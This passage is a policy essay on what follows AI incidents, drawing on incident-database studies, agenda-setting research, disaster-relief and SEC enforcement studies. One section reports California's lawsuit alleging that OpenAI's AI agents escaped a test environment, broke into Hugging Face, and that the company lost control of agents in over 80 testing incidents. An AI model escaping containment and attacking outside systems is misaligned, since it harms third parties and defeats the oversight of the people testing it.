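*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts with AI incidents and looks at who responded. It covers 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a database built mostly from news stories. The researchers used a language model to extract what happened after each incident from its summary and the linked articles.

| Response | Share of incidents | Share in which officials took this action |
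|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% | 0.3% |
| Investigation | 34% | 21% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 17% | 2% |
| Punishment, such as a fine or a ban | 11% | 10% |
| Compensation | 6% | 1% |

Officials investigated about a fifth of the incidents and punished somebody in about a tenth. These rates are not obviously low, because such incidents often involve no clear breach of the law. When Xiao and colleagues checked the model, it matched human coders on the action 87% of the time and on who had taken it 79% of the time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

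Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators detected 95% of them. The researchers found signs of a recall, suspension or withdrawal in 57.5%. That is several times the rate in the AIAAIC study, where companies or officials removed content or recalled a product in 11% of incidents and discontinued a product in 4%. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues searched the reports for keywords, and a report can contain the word "shutdown" even if no system was shut down.

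The researchers found that companies appeared to comply with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of incidents they had detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of incidents detected by others. But the researchers used the method of detection as part of their evidence of monitoring, so their method produced some of this difference. The first group also had only 24 incidents. They also judged events from as early as 2020 against a law that the EU passed in 2024 and whose rules for high-risk systems have been delayed. The "non-compliance" rate of 60–87%, depending on the category of risk, has the same problem. It may reflect which companies describe their monitoring in public, but it can't show which types of harm officials pursue.

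Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) present the largest collection of responses to AI incidents in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They used a language model to extract responses from 9,705 entries in three incident databases, and could classify the responses in 6,893 entries, or 71%. That share includes company apologies and promises not yet kept, so it is not a rate of official action. Even the legal categories are broad enough to include a court's fine on lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT, which punished the chatbot's users rather than its maker.

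Popchanovska and colleagues also read just one article per entry, usually the first, so they would miss an investigation that opened six months later. They were most likely to miss official responses in slow cases, and cases about hidden discrimination tend to be slow. The researchers did not remove duplicates when an event appeared in more than one database, so the best-known incidents could count several times.

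All these studies begin with events that reached the news, so they cannot properly test whether oversight follows visibility. Suppose that two kinds of harm each occur 10,000 times. Journalists report 1,000 cases of the first and 10 of the second, and officials act on a fifth of the reported cases. A study of news stories would show a 20% response rate for both kinds, suggesting that officials treat them alike, when officials had acted on 2% of all cases of the first kind and 0.02% of the second.

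The bias can also run the other way. Officials sometimes act on confidential complaints, and the incident becomes news only when they impose a fine. It then enters the database together with the official response. A study could therefore find a very high rate of punishment among obscure companies because the unpunished cases never became public.

### European fines

European data protection authorities may offer a contrast, because they enforce rules on how organisations handle personal data rather than how they advertise. Spain's authority fined Plastic Forte, a manufacturer, for using facial recognition without proper consent. Sweden's authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition without authorisation. In 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company temporarily blocked ChatGPT there.

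The European cases involved an obscure factory, a police force and the world's best-known chatbot, a more varied group than the FTC's targets, and none depended on marketing. They were still fairly easy to prove. A regulator that finds facial recognition in use can ask for the consent forms or the legal authorisation, and doesn't have to show that the system misidentified anyone. Three examples that researchers happened to cite are not enough to tell how often European authorities act against little-known companies. A fair comparison with the FTC would need a complete list of official decisions about AI.

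### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The suit is highly visible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta announced an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and filed suit less than seven weeks later.

Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, although the state already had a law on frontier models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled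 the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored. OpenAI said in August that it was adding isolation and monitoring, and that the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint also shows how scrutiny reveals more harm. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the state's investigators about more than 80. Bonta's office says the company gave few details about them and obstructed the investigation. Nobody knows how many similar incidents a less prominent developer would report if California subpoenaed it.

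California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might instead count every customer who relied on a misleading statement, and the total could be enormous. The orders on how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either sum.

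Like other actions against OpenAI, the suit is weak evidence that fame drives enforcement. Bonta invokes the fear of catastrophe by quoting OpenAI employees on the danger of an irreversible loss of control. The evidence was also unusually easy to get, since the victim had discovered the attack and OpenAI had admitted it. Part of the legal argument resembles the FTC's case against Workado, since the state compares what OpenAI said about its product with what happened.

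### Proof, fame and politics

Of the five explanations, ease of proof fits the FTC's cases best. Fame would predict different defendants. The ease of watching a few firms doesn't explain the cases, because small online schemes are numerous and can reappear under new names. Fear of catastrophe doesn't explain a case about a bad detector of AI-written text. Legal powers matter, since the FTC can enforce a broad ban on deception, but the Rite Aid case shows that the agency could have brought more cases about what systems do.

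A competing explanation is that the FTC responds to complaints. This fits the business schemes equally well, since their victims knew they had lost a lot of money. It fits Workado and IntelliVision less well, because their customers could not easily tell that the accuracy claims were wrong. Politics also has an influence, which the five explanations leave out. The FTC's leadership and its view of the Rytr case both changed between 2024 and 2025, although the evidence about Rytr's tool had not become weaker.

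Salience is a more plausible explanation for the states. Attorneys general are mostly elected, they made far more statements about AI than they brought cases, and the few companies they pursued in early 2026 were AI firms rather than users of screening or scoring software. But they could have pursued the same companies because a few firms are easy to watch, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from Troutman's anonymous entries.

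These counts don't show whether enforcers neglect the most harmful systems, because nobody has measured the harm done by the systems they left alone. But most of the FTC's AI cases were against obscure companies that had made false promises in public, where the agency could read them. That makes it less plausible that the FTC passed over biased hiring or lending software because it was busy suing famous laboratories.

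## How does news coverage change what governments act on?

Ofcom investigated X after widespread reports about Grok, but Grok was also causing a great deal of harm. Bad events attract reporters and officials at the same time, so it is hard to show that one group influenced the other. The best evidence that coverage has an effect of its own comes from foreign disaster relief, and there is much less evidence on AI.

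### Four theories of attention

Legislators, officials and voters can think about only a few issues at once. Political scientists call the issues that get serious attention the "agenda", and they have several theories of how an issue gets onto it.

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters considered most important were almost exactly the ones the news covered most. McCombs and Shaw argued that people have little direct experience of most national issues, so they treat prominent, repeated coverage as a sign that an issue matters. A correlation from one town can't show whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or followed them. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), some scholars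 argue that audiences now choose among too many outlets to share an agenda, but a Swedish study found that issues with heavy coverage in traditional media came to seem more important to the public over time. If newspapers write more about deepfakes than about automated credit scoring, agenda-setting theory predicts that people will call deepfakes the bigger problem, even if they have applied for several loans and never seen a deepfake.

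In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. A dramatic event alerts the public to a problem that experts already knew about, and people are briefly enthusiastic about solving it. They lose interest when they realise that the solution would be expensive or would inconvenience many of them. Agencies and laws created at the peak of interest usually survive. Downs expected this cycle when a minority suffers from a problem and the arrangements behind it benefit many others, as is the case with much screening software. His theory predicts that legislators will introduce most of their bills on AI-made nude images within a year or two of the Grok episode and few afterwards, even if the number of images stays the same.

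John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some scandals lead to laws and others don't. Kingdon separates three streams of activity, as Schiff (2023) describes in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. People identify problems, specialists work out solutions, and politics makes a government more or less willing to act. When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and advocates with a proposal ready try to push it through. We would therefore expect a scandal over hiring software to change the law where officials already have a workable draft, and to fade where they don't. The theory also makes sense of Robodebt, which stayed in the news for years while ministers were unwilling to stop it.

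In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that small groups of specialists run most policies and change them very little. Occasionally outsiders change how a subject is presented, as opponents of nuclear power did when they turned a debate about cheap energy into one about danger. New people then get involved, which attracts more attention, and policy can change quickly. This predicts that rules on a particular use of AI will hardly change for years, and then several governments will act within months of one another. The three state frontier laws fit this pattern, but they share a template, which could explain why they came close together even if news coverage had no effect.

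### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, which released American relief, but made no declaration for the later, slightly deadlier one.

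*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether news coverage affects US disaster relief, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19% of them, and the US networks' evening news covered about 10%.

Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief than comparable ones that did not. Accounting for the numbers killed and affected reduced the gap to between 13 and 16 points. The remaining gap might still reflect need, because reporters and diplomats may both know how badly off the survivors are, which a death toll doesn't show. Officials who have already decided to help may also tip off the press.

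Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changes news coverage but is unrelated to how much relief a disaster calls for, and the Olympics fit well. Evening news on the three main networks lasted half an hour, and the Games took up some of that time without affecting how severe a disaster was. If disasters during the Games get less relief, the lost coverage is the likely reason. The researchers' other measure, "news pressure", was the number of minutes a typical broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the top three stories took up 16½ minutes.

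During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and 6 points less likely to get relief. When the news spent an extra 2.4 minutes on its top three stories, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 points and its chance of relief by about 3. The researchers estimated that a disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one at an ordinary time to have the same chance of relief. One in the busiest news period had to kill about six times as many as one in the quietest.

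Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives a rough estimate of the effect of coverage on relief. With the Olympics alone, the estimate is more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise the method is. Using both measures, and accounting for the numbers of people killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate 68 points, with a standard error of about 25. The true effect could be as small as about 20 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

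The 68-point effect applies only to borderline disasters, which networks cover when there is little other news. A huge earthquake will get relief and a minor landslide won't, regardless of television coverage. Across all disasters, the researchers think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The Olympics might distract officials as well as journalists. However, the result held when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the four summer Games that had caused political disputes. The estimated effect of coverage was also similar, though less precise, when they excluded the third of each year with the heaviest news pressure. These checks make distracted officials a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

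The study also doesn't show why coverage matters. Viewers may lobby their representatives, politicians may want credit for responding to a televised tragedy, or officials may take a news story as a sign that the public cares. A declaration also committed fairly little money initially. It let an ambassador spend up to $25,000, though much more aid could follow. The closest equivalent for AI is a regulator's letter or the opening of an inquiry, rather than a statute that needs a majority in two chambers.

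### Sudden disasters and slow ones

The networks were much more likely to cover some kinds of disaster than others. The last column below shows how many people each kind had to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, holding constant the country, the date and the number of people affected.

| Disaster | Share that networks covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
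|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The figure for food shortages is the most striking and the least reliable. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives it for droughts.) The sample contained only 38 food shortages, and the ratio comes from extrapolating a statistical model. Changing the model's estimate for food shortages by one standard error would multiply or divide the ratio by about five. The broad pattern is more reliable, since the networks covered around 30% of eruptions and earthquakes but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. A disaster in Africa also needed about 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to get the same coverage.

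*Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) found a similar preference in recent news, using reports from 466 news sources in 123 countries on 3,769 disasters abroad. In the three days after an earthquake, articles about the affected country rose by 7.4%. The increase was 2.9% after technological accidents such as transport crashes, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. The paper found no robust increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

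A drought develops over months, so a three-day window could miss most of the reporting on it. The pattern was the same with a week on either side, but that is still short for a drought. The short window is less likely to explain the result for floods, because many floods begin suddenly. If AI coverage works in the same way, a break-in by AI agents on a particular day will get more coverage than a scoring model that is slightly unfair for years.

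General political coverage may matter, as well as coverage of a particular harm. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, studied 200 US disasters and House votes on 1,525 bills. Just after a disaster, the evening news covered less politics, and members became more likely to vote the way their special-interest donors wanted. Members with less to fear from voters may have followed their own convictions, so Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that donations bought the votes. The finding still makes it more plausible that low public attention helped the opponents of laws like Colorado's.

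### Which AI risks does the press cover?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles about AI published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

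Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 25–45% of articles, depending on the country, and malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, in 31–39%. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 16–26%. The smallest category, at 9% overall, covered overreliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human agency. Sharma and colleagues looked for the kinds of harm in this last category in Claude conversations.

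Journalists therefore did cover discrimination, but the category doesn't separate famous products from obscure ones. Among right-leaning American outlets, 36% of articles mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and their complaints included Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour. The share was 25% among left-leaning outlets, which wrote about mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about 18% of the articles they selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leaves out a lot of subscription journalism.

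A category with a small share of coverage can still get too much attention if its share of the harm is smaller, as it would with 9% of the coverage and 5% of the harm.

### Does coverage come before government action on AI?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) provides the closest test, comparing *New York Times* articles about AI with tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when the *Times* published unusually many articles (one standard deviation more), members posted about 13% more tweets about AI. Together they averaged fewer than seven a week, so the increase was less than one tweet. More tweets from Congress also went with about 8% more articles, so the influence could run either way. The evidence that articles in one week predicted tweets in later weeks was borderline, and Schiff warns against treating the links as causal. For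 ethical issues alone, the link between articles and tweets was not statistically significant. Tweeting also takes far less effort than holding a hearing or passing a bill.

Government action can also create news. Bruinsma and colleagues describe research that found coverage of generative AI spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. A reporter who writes about a bill in committee is responding to legislators, even though the article comes out before the bill becomes law.

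*The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018) found that about 42% of US federal laws followed a period of heavy and unusually similar coverage of their subject. The paper used a Granger test, which checks whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of another based only on its own past. Such a test can show that coverage tends to come first, but not that it caused the law. For example, newspaper articles on children's privacy doubled between 1995 and 1999, but Congress was already considering its main law on the subject in 1998. None of the paper's examples concerned AI.

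On other subjects, news coverage and government action are not always even correlated. *Shifting Narratives* (2025), a study of homelessness in the United States, found that years with more articles did not have noticeably more bills. Yearly totals give only a handful of data points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Schiff's earlier study provides the strongest evidence against the idea that publicity sets the AI agenda. It examined 63 documents on AI policy that the US government published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020. By then, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes had caused well-publicised scandals, but only 10 of the documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest. About 96% of the events they cited concerned matters such as technical advances, industry adoption and military competition. Yet 57 of the 63 discussed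 ethics in some way. Officials may have become interested in bias because of a news story they didn't cite, but Schiff also found that their general statements about ethics often did not lead to specific proposals.

Influences other than the press also affect what governments act on. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, Chinnu Parinandi reports that US states were less likely to adopt AI policies between 2018 and 2022 when inflation or unemployment rose. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence in six Senate hearings on AI oversight. Three had general titles about regulating AI, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. No title mentioned hiring, lending, insurance or welfare. These subjects are what we would expect if salience mattered, although witnesses could raise others at the hearings.

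No study seems to have isolated the effect of news coverage on AI bills, hearings or investigations yet. Researchers could apply the Olympic method by comparing AI incidents from busy and quiet news weeks, but they would need a list of incidents that doesn't depend on news coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg took their disasters from a database that relies mainly on the United Nations, governments and relief organisations, so it included many that no American network had mentioned. AI incident databases rely mostly on the news. If the Olympics pushed an AI incident out of the news altogether, it would probably be missing from these databases, and researchers could not check whether officials had ignored it.

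### When the news is a good guide

Following the news would be a reasonable way to choose cases if journalists covered harms roughly in proportion to their severity, and to some extent they do. Fetzer and Garg found that disasters with more deaths generally got more coverage, with a marked rise above 20 deaths. In the American data, ten times as many deaths raised the chances of both coverage and relief by about 10 percentage points.

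News coverage depended much less on suffering that didn't kill. When ten times as many people were injured, homeless or otherwise affected, the chance of relief rose by about 10 percentage points, but the chance of coverage rose by only 3. Officials were evidently using information that didn't come from television. This suggests that a regulator with its own figures could handle diffuse harm better than one that follows the news.

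Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues offer a more general defence of journalists in *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*. They argue that a broadcaster that wants only to help viewers can't report everything, so it should choose facts surprising enough to change what viewers would do. They compared this standard with American evening news from 1968 to 2013. The networks seemed to favour bad unemployment news over good, and American deaths in Iraq over those in Afghanistan. Both apparent biases shrank greatly or disappeared once the researchers accounted for how surprising each piece of news was.

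Surprise might likewise justify covering a new kind of AI failure more than a familiar one. But a regulator also needs to know about harm that continues unchanged. If an insurer's software wrongly rejects 2,000 claims every month, the thirtieth month causes the same loss as the first but is no longer news. The model also assumes that the broadcaster already knows the facts, but journalists may know no more than anyone else about an error inside a scoring system.

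Reporters can sometimes find such errors, however. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with exposing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and problems with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS by obtaining the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checking who had later been charged with new crimes. In 2016 it reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk, a pattern no defendant could have found from a single score. The company behind the score disputed the analysis, and statisticians still argue about which measure of fairness is appropriate.

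This kind of reporting can make a hidden harm visible, but it depends on access to records. ProPublica got the scores from a sheriff's office through a public records request. Reporters generally can't use such a request to make a private bank or employer open its files.

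## How do regulators with few staff choose their cases?

Regulators can often demand files that reporters cannot get, but they have enough staff to examine only a small share of the organisations they oversee. They can wait for somebody to bring them a problem or look for problems themselves. Most do some of both, and the balance affects which harms they find.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

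The names political scientists still use for the two approaches come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's activities for violations of what legislators wanted. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and object to them, and it responds when they do. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives yearly budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm comes from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for medical care, and Congress investigated and passed a law in response.

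McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress could control agencies even though it did little direct monitoring, which looked like neglect. As Bawn explains in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (1994), interest groups would report an agency that misbehaved, and the prospect of those reports would deter some misbehaviour.

Agencies face the same choice when they oversee companies. In complaint-driven oversight, they act after victims, journalists or rivals report a problem. In proactive inspection, they choose which companies to examine without waiting for a complaint.

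Waiting for complaints takes little staff time because other people do the searching. Suppose that 10,000 employers use screening software, 100 of them use it unlawfully, and one inspection takes a month of staff time. An inspector who picks employers at random will find an offender about once every 100 months, though good data on where violations are likely would improve on that. If half of all complaints point to a real offender, an inspector who follows complaints will find one every two months. But this inspector finds only offenders whose victims complain. If 90 of the 100 offenders use software whose victims can't tell that anything went wrong, the inspector will never hear of those 90, and the agency will still look efficient in its own records.

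The people who raise alarms also have their own interests. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) calls them "sentinels" and reviews two ways they can mislead. People complain when an official wrongly denies them a benefit, but not when an official wrongly grants them one. And a sentinel with extreme views may raise so many alarms over small matters that the overseer stops listening. The first problem also arises with AI. A borrower is unlikely to object when a faulty model approves a loan they can't afford, and Claude users rated potentially harmful conversations better than average.

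Bawn adds that organised groups have an advantage. A trade association already has the expertise to understand a regulator's decision, while unorganised people must spend time and money to find out how it affects them. For victims of biased algorithms, this can take more time and money than they have. Kim and Eisler (2026) write in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that "plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see", and blame the difficulty of suing on this lack of information rather than on the law.

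### Which fraud victims complain

Fraud is a fairly good case for seeing what complaint counts miss, because researchers can ask people whether they have lost money to fraud and whether they told anyone. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, the victim had complained to someone beyond family and friends. Most of those complaints went to a business involved in the sale, with 30% of victims complaining to the seller or manufacturer and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Fewer than 3% complained to any government body. Including the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about companies, raises the figure only to 4.8%.

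If 5% of the victims of every fraud complained, the largest frauds would still produce the most complaints, and a regulator could manage with that. But complaint rates vary between frauds. About 20% of the victims of debt-relief frauds complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products. If each fraud had 100,000 victims, the regulator would see about 20,000 complaints about debt relief and fewer than 1,000 about weight-loss products.

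People seem to complain more when the fraud leaves an obvious trace. Of victims billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. A strange charge shows up on a bank statement, but a computer's owner may never be sure whether it needed the repair. Both figures come from victims who knew enough to describe the purchase to an interviewer. They leave out people who never learned of their loss, so complaint rates for the most hidden harms must be lower still.

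Complainants also differ from other victims. Anderson found that people with more education complained more, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant. Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, checked this without relying on people's memories by comparing complaints with lists of victims from the agency's enforcement cases. Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?* examined four cases and found that the number of complaints was "several orders of magnitude" below the number of victims. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2018) found much lower complaint rates in areas with large minority populations. In later work on nine cases, victims in heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as victims in heavily white areas. These comparisons are between neighbourhoods, so they don't show exactly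 which victims within each one did not complain.

Complaints still contain useful information, since Raval also found higher complaint rates in areas with more victims. An agency can get more of them by making it easier to complain. In October 2020 the FTC cut its online form from seven steps to two and told users that a report would help protect their community. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, found that completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The site had no more visitors than before, but more of them finished the form. The gap between white and minority areas did not close. The increase was largest for telemarketing and impostor scams, in which many people get a call and few lose money. Even if complaints to every government body rose by 28%, under 4% of victims would complain to one.

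### How the SEC opens investigations

The best evidence on how a regulator picks its cases concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American companies that sell shares to the public. Its investigations are normally secret. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2019) covers all those closed between 2000 and 2017, and found that only 19% of the companies initially disclosed that they were under investigation. A study of public charges alone would miss the cases that the SEC dropped, just as a list of the Federal Trade Commission's announced AI cases misses the ones that agency dropped.

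Holzman, Marshall and Schmidt (2024), in *When are firms on the hot seat?*, got around this by obtaining more than a decade of records on formal investigations, including those that ended without charges, through freedom-of-information requests. They tested three kinds of motive and found that all three predicted which companies the SEC investigated. The table draws on Marshall's explanation of the results in the Leeds School of Business's *Who Gets Investigated?*

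| Motive | Examples | Influence when offices are busy | Chance of public charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of non-compliance | New regulations that affect the company, complex or innovative business, pressure to beat earnings forecasts | Stronger | Higher |
| Outside scrutiny | Concerns from analysts, the media or litigators | Stronger | Lower |
| Public trigger events | Corrected accounts, late filings, lawsuits, departing executives, credit downgrades | Unchanged | Higher |

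Marshall and colleagues think the SEC investigates companies under outside scrutiny partly to protect its reputation. If analysts and reporters have already raised concerns about a company, the SEC will look negligent if it does nothing and the concerns turn out to be right. That risk would lead it to open some cases on weak evidence, which fits the lower rate of charges.

The career results support the same conclusion. SEC staff in offices that opened more investigations were promoted more often and were less likely to leave, while the outcomes of the investigations made little difference. That doesn't prove that managers reward lawyers for opening investigations, because an office with plenty of good leads might also be a good place to build a career. But if managers do, a lawyer has little reason to pass over a prominent company just because the case looks weak.

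When the SEC's regional offices were busy, they opened fewer investigations, and both outside scrutiny and signs of non-compliance had more influence on which ones they opened. The greater influence of scrutiny is surprising, because we might expect busy offices to drop the cases that mainly protected the agency's image. Investigations based on non-compliance or trigger events were more likely to end in charges specifically when offices were busy, perhaps because the shortage of staff made the SEC choose them more carefully.

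*Wearing Out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2019) appears to contradict this finding about trigger events. It found that an office with a large backlog was much less likely to open an investigation after several common triggers. Both results could be true. Suppose a trigger makes an investigation five times as likely whether or not the office is busy. If the chance without a trigger is 2% in quiet times and 1% in busy ones, the chance after a trigger is 10% in quiet times and 5% in busy ones.

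In the study, outside scrutiny includes analysts and litigators as well as reporters, and lawsuits also appear among the trigger events, so the study does not isolate the effect of the press. A lower rate of charges among cases opened in response to scrutiny also does not prove that the SEC opened too many of them. Suppose that 30% of these cases lead to charges, compared with 50% of cases that follow a trigger. If the triggers that the SEC ignored were so minor that only 10% would have led to charges, moving staff to them would produce fewer charges. To judge the SEC's choices, we would need to compare the weakest cases it opened with the strongest ones it turned down.

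Evidence also suggests that the SEC puts its effort into serious cases. *The road not taken* compares companies the SEC sanctioned for misreporting with companies that settled private class actions but that the SEC left alone. It finds that, after accounting for backlogs at the SEC and in the courts, the sanctioned companies had misreported larger amounts over longer periods.

### A scandal at the SEC

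A 2010 scandal shows more directly that reputation affects how many cases the SEC opens. The agency's inspector general revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography at work. It later emerged that some of them worked in six of the SEC's 11 regional offices. *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?*, by James Blann and Roger White on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares those six offices with the other five.

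In the quarter when the scandal broke, the six offices increased their new investigations of public companies by about 145% relative to the others, from roughly two each to five. They did so again a year later, in the quarter after a judge ordered the SEC to identify them. Each surge lasted about one quarter. The offices also seem to have sped up serious cases already under way. Companies in Atlanta or Denver had presumably not become more dishonest than companies elsewhere in the same three months, so pressure on the offices explains the surges much better than a change in harm does.

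The public could not see how many investigations each office had opened, so Blann and White conclude that the offices were trying to satisfy their superiors and Congress. Press coverage may therefore influence regulators mainly by worrying the people they report to. With only 11 offices, the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

### Small investors and negative headlines

Harm to small investors is often spread across many people, and someone with a few hundred dollars of shares has little reason to study a company's accounts. Iselin, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting wall street or main street*, looked at how the SEC treats companies with many such shareholders. One SEC division reviews companies' filings and sends them questions, which can correct a problem early, and another punishes violations. Companies with more small investors got less review but more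 enforcement.

The timing matters because punishing a company can also hurt its shareholders, who might have lost less if the SEC had found the problem early. The researchers cite the possible explanation that large investors pay attention to the SEC's reviews and would embarrass its staff over careless work. They concede that less monitoring and more punishment could be the best mix for these companies, but none of the SEC staff they spoke to had suggested that the mix was deliberate.

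A regulator can evidently have sensible rules about diffuse harm and still examine it late. The SEC's 2017 enforcement manual lists nine considerations for ranking cases, including widespread harm, a large number of victims, vulnerable victims, and markets where misconduct is hard to detect. Publicity is not on the list, although one consideration is the chance to send a strong message of deterrence, which could favour well-known targets.

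In China, press coverage seems to speed up enforcement even though the state tightly controls the media. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied corporate violations from 1998 to 2018 in *Media Attention and Regulatory Efficiency of Corporate Violations*. Authorities were quicker to investigate and punish companies with more negative coverage, and political connections did not weaken this relationship. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the media help to govern companies.

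This sounds more favourable to the press than the American results, but the two studies measured different things. Every company in the Chinese sample had committed a violation, so the study could not show how often negative stories led regulators to investigate an innocent company. It also could not include undiscovered violations. Jiang and colleagues accounted for other influences, but worse frauds may still have attracted both reporters and regulators. Together, the studies suggest that coverage gets regulators to act sooner, and that some of the cases they open under outside pressure are weak.

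### Two complaints in two years

Like the SEC, AI regulators have more possible targets than staff, can choose which to pursue, and risk embarrassment if they ignore a company that later causes a scandal. If busy SEC offices gave more weight to outside scrutiny, an AI regulator with very few staff might too.

The SEC has much better information than AI regulators do. Every listed company must send it regular financial reports, and a company that corrects its accounts announces its own mistake. Analysts and lawyers can also earn money by finding problems. An employer that uses screening software usually files nothing about it with a regulator, and the software's errors don't lead to a public correction. The signals that most often led the SEC to charges are therefore scarce for AI systems that get little notice, so regulators are left with complaints and publicity. By contrast, the frontier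 laws will require famous developers to report certain incidents. This suggests that AI regulators depend on visibility more than the SEC does, but nobody seems to have tested the idea with records of AI investigations.

The most detailed evidence on how an AI regulator handles complaints comes from New York City, where the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law on automated hiring tools. The state comptroller audited the department's work for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about such tools in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

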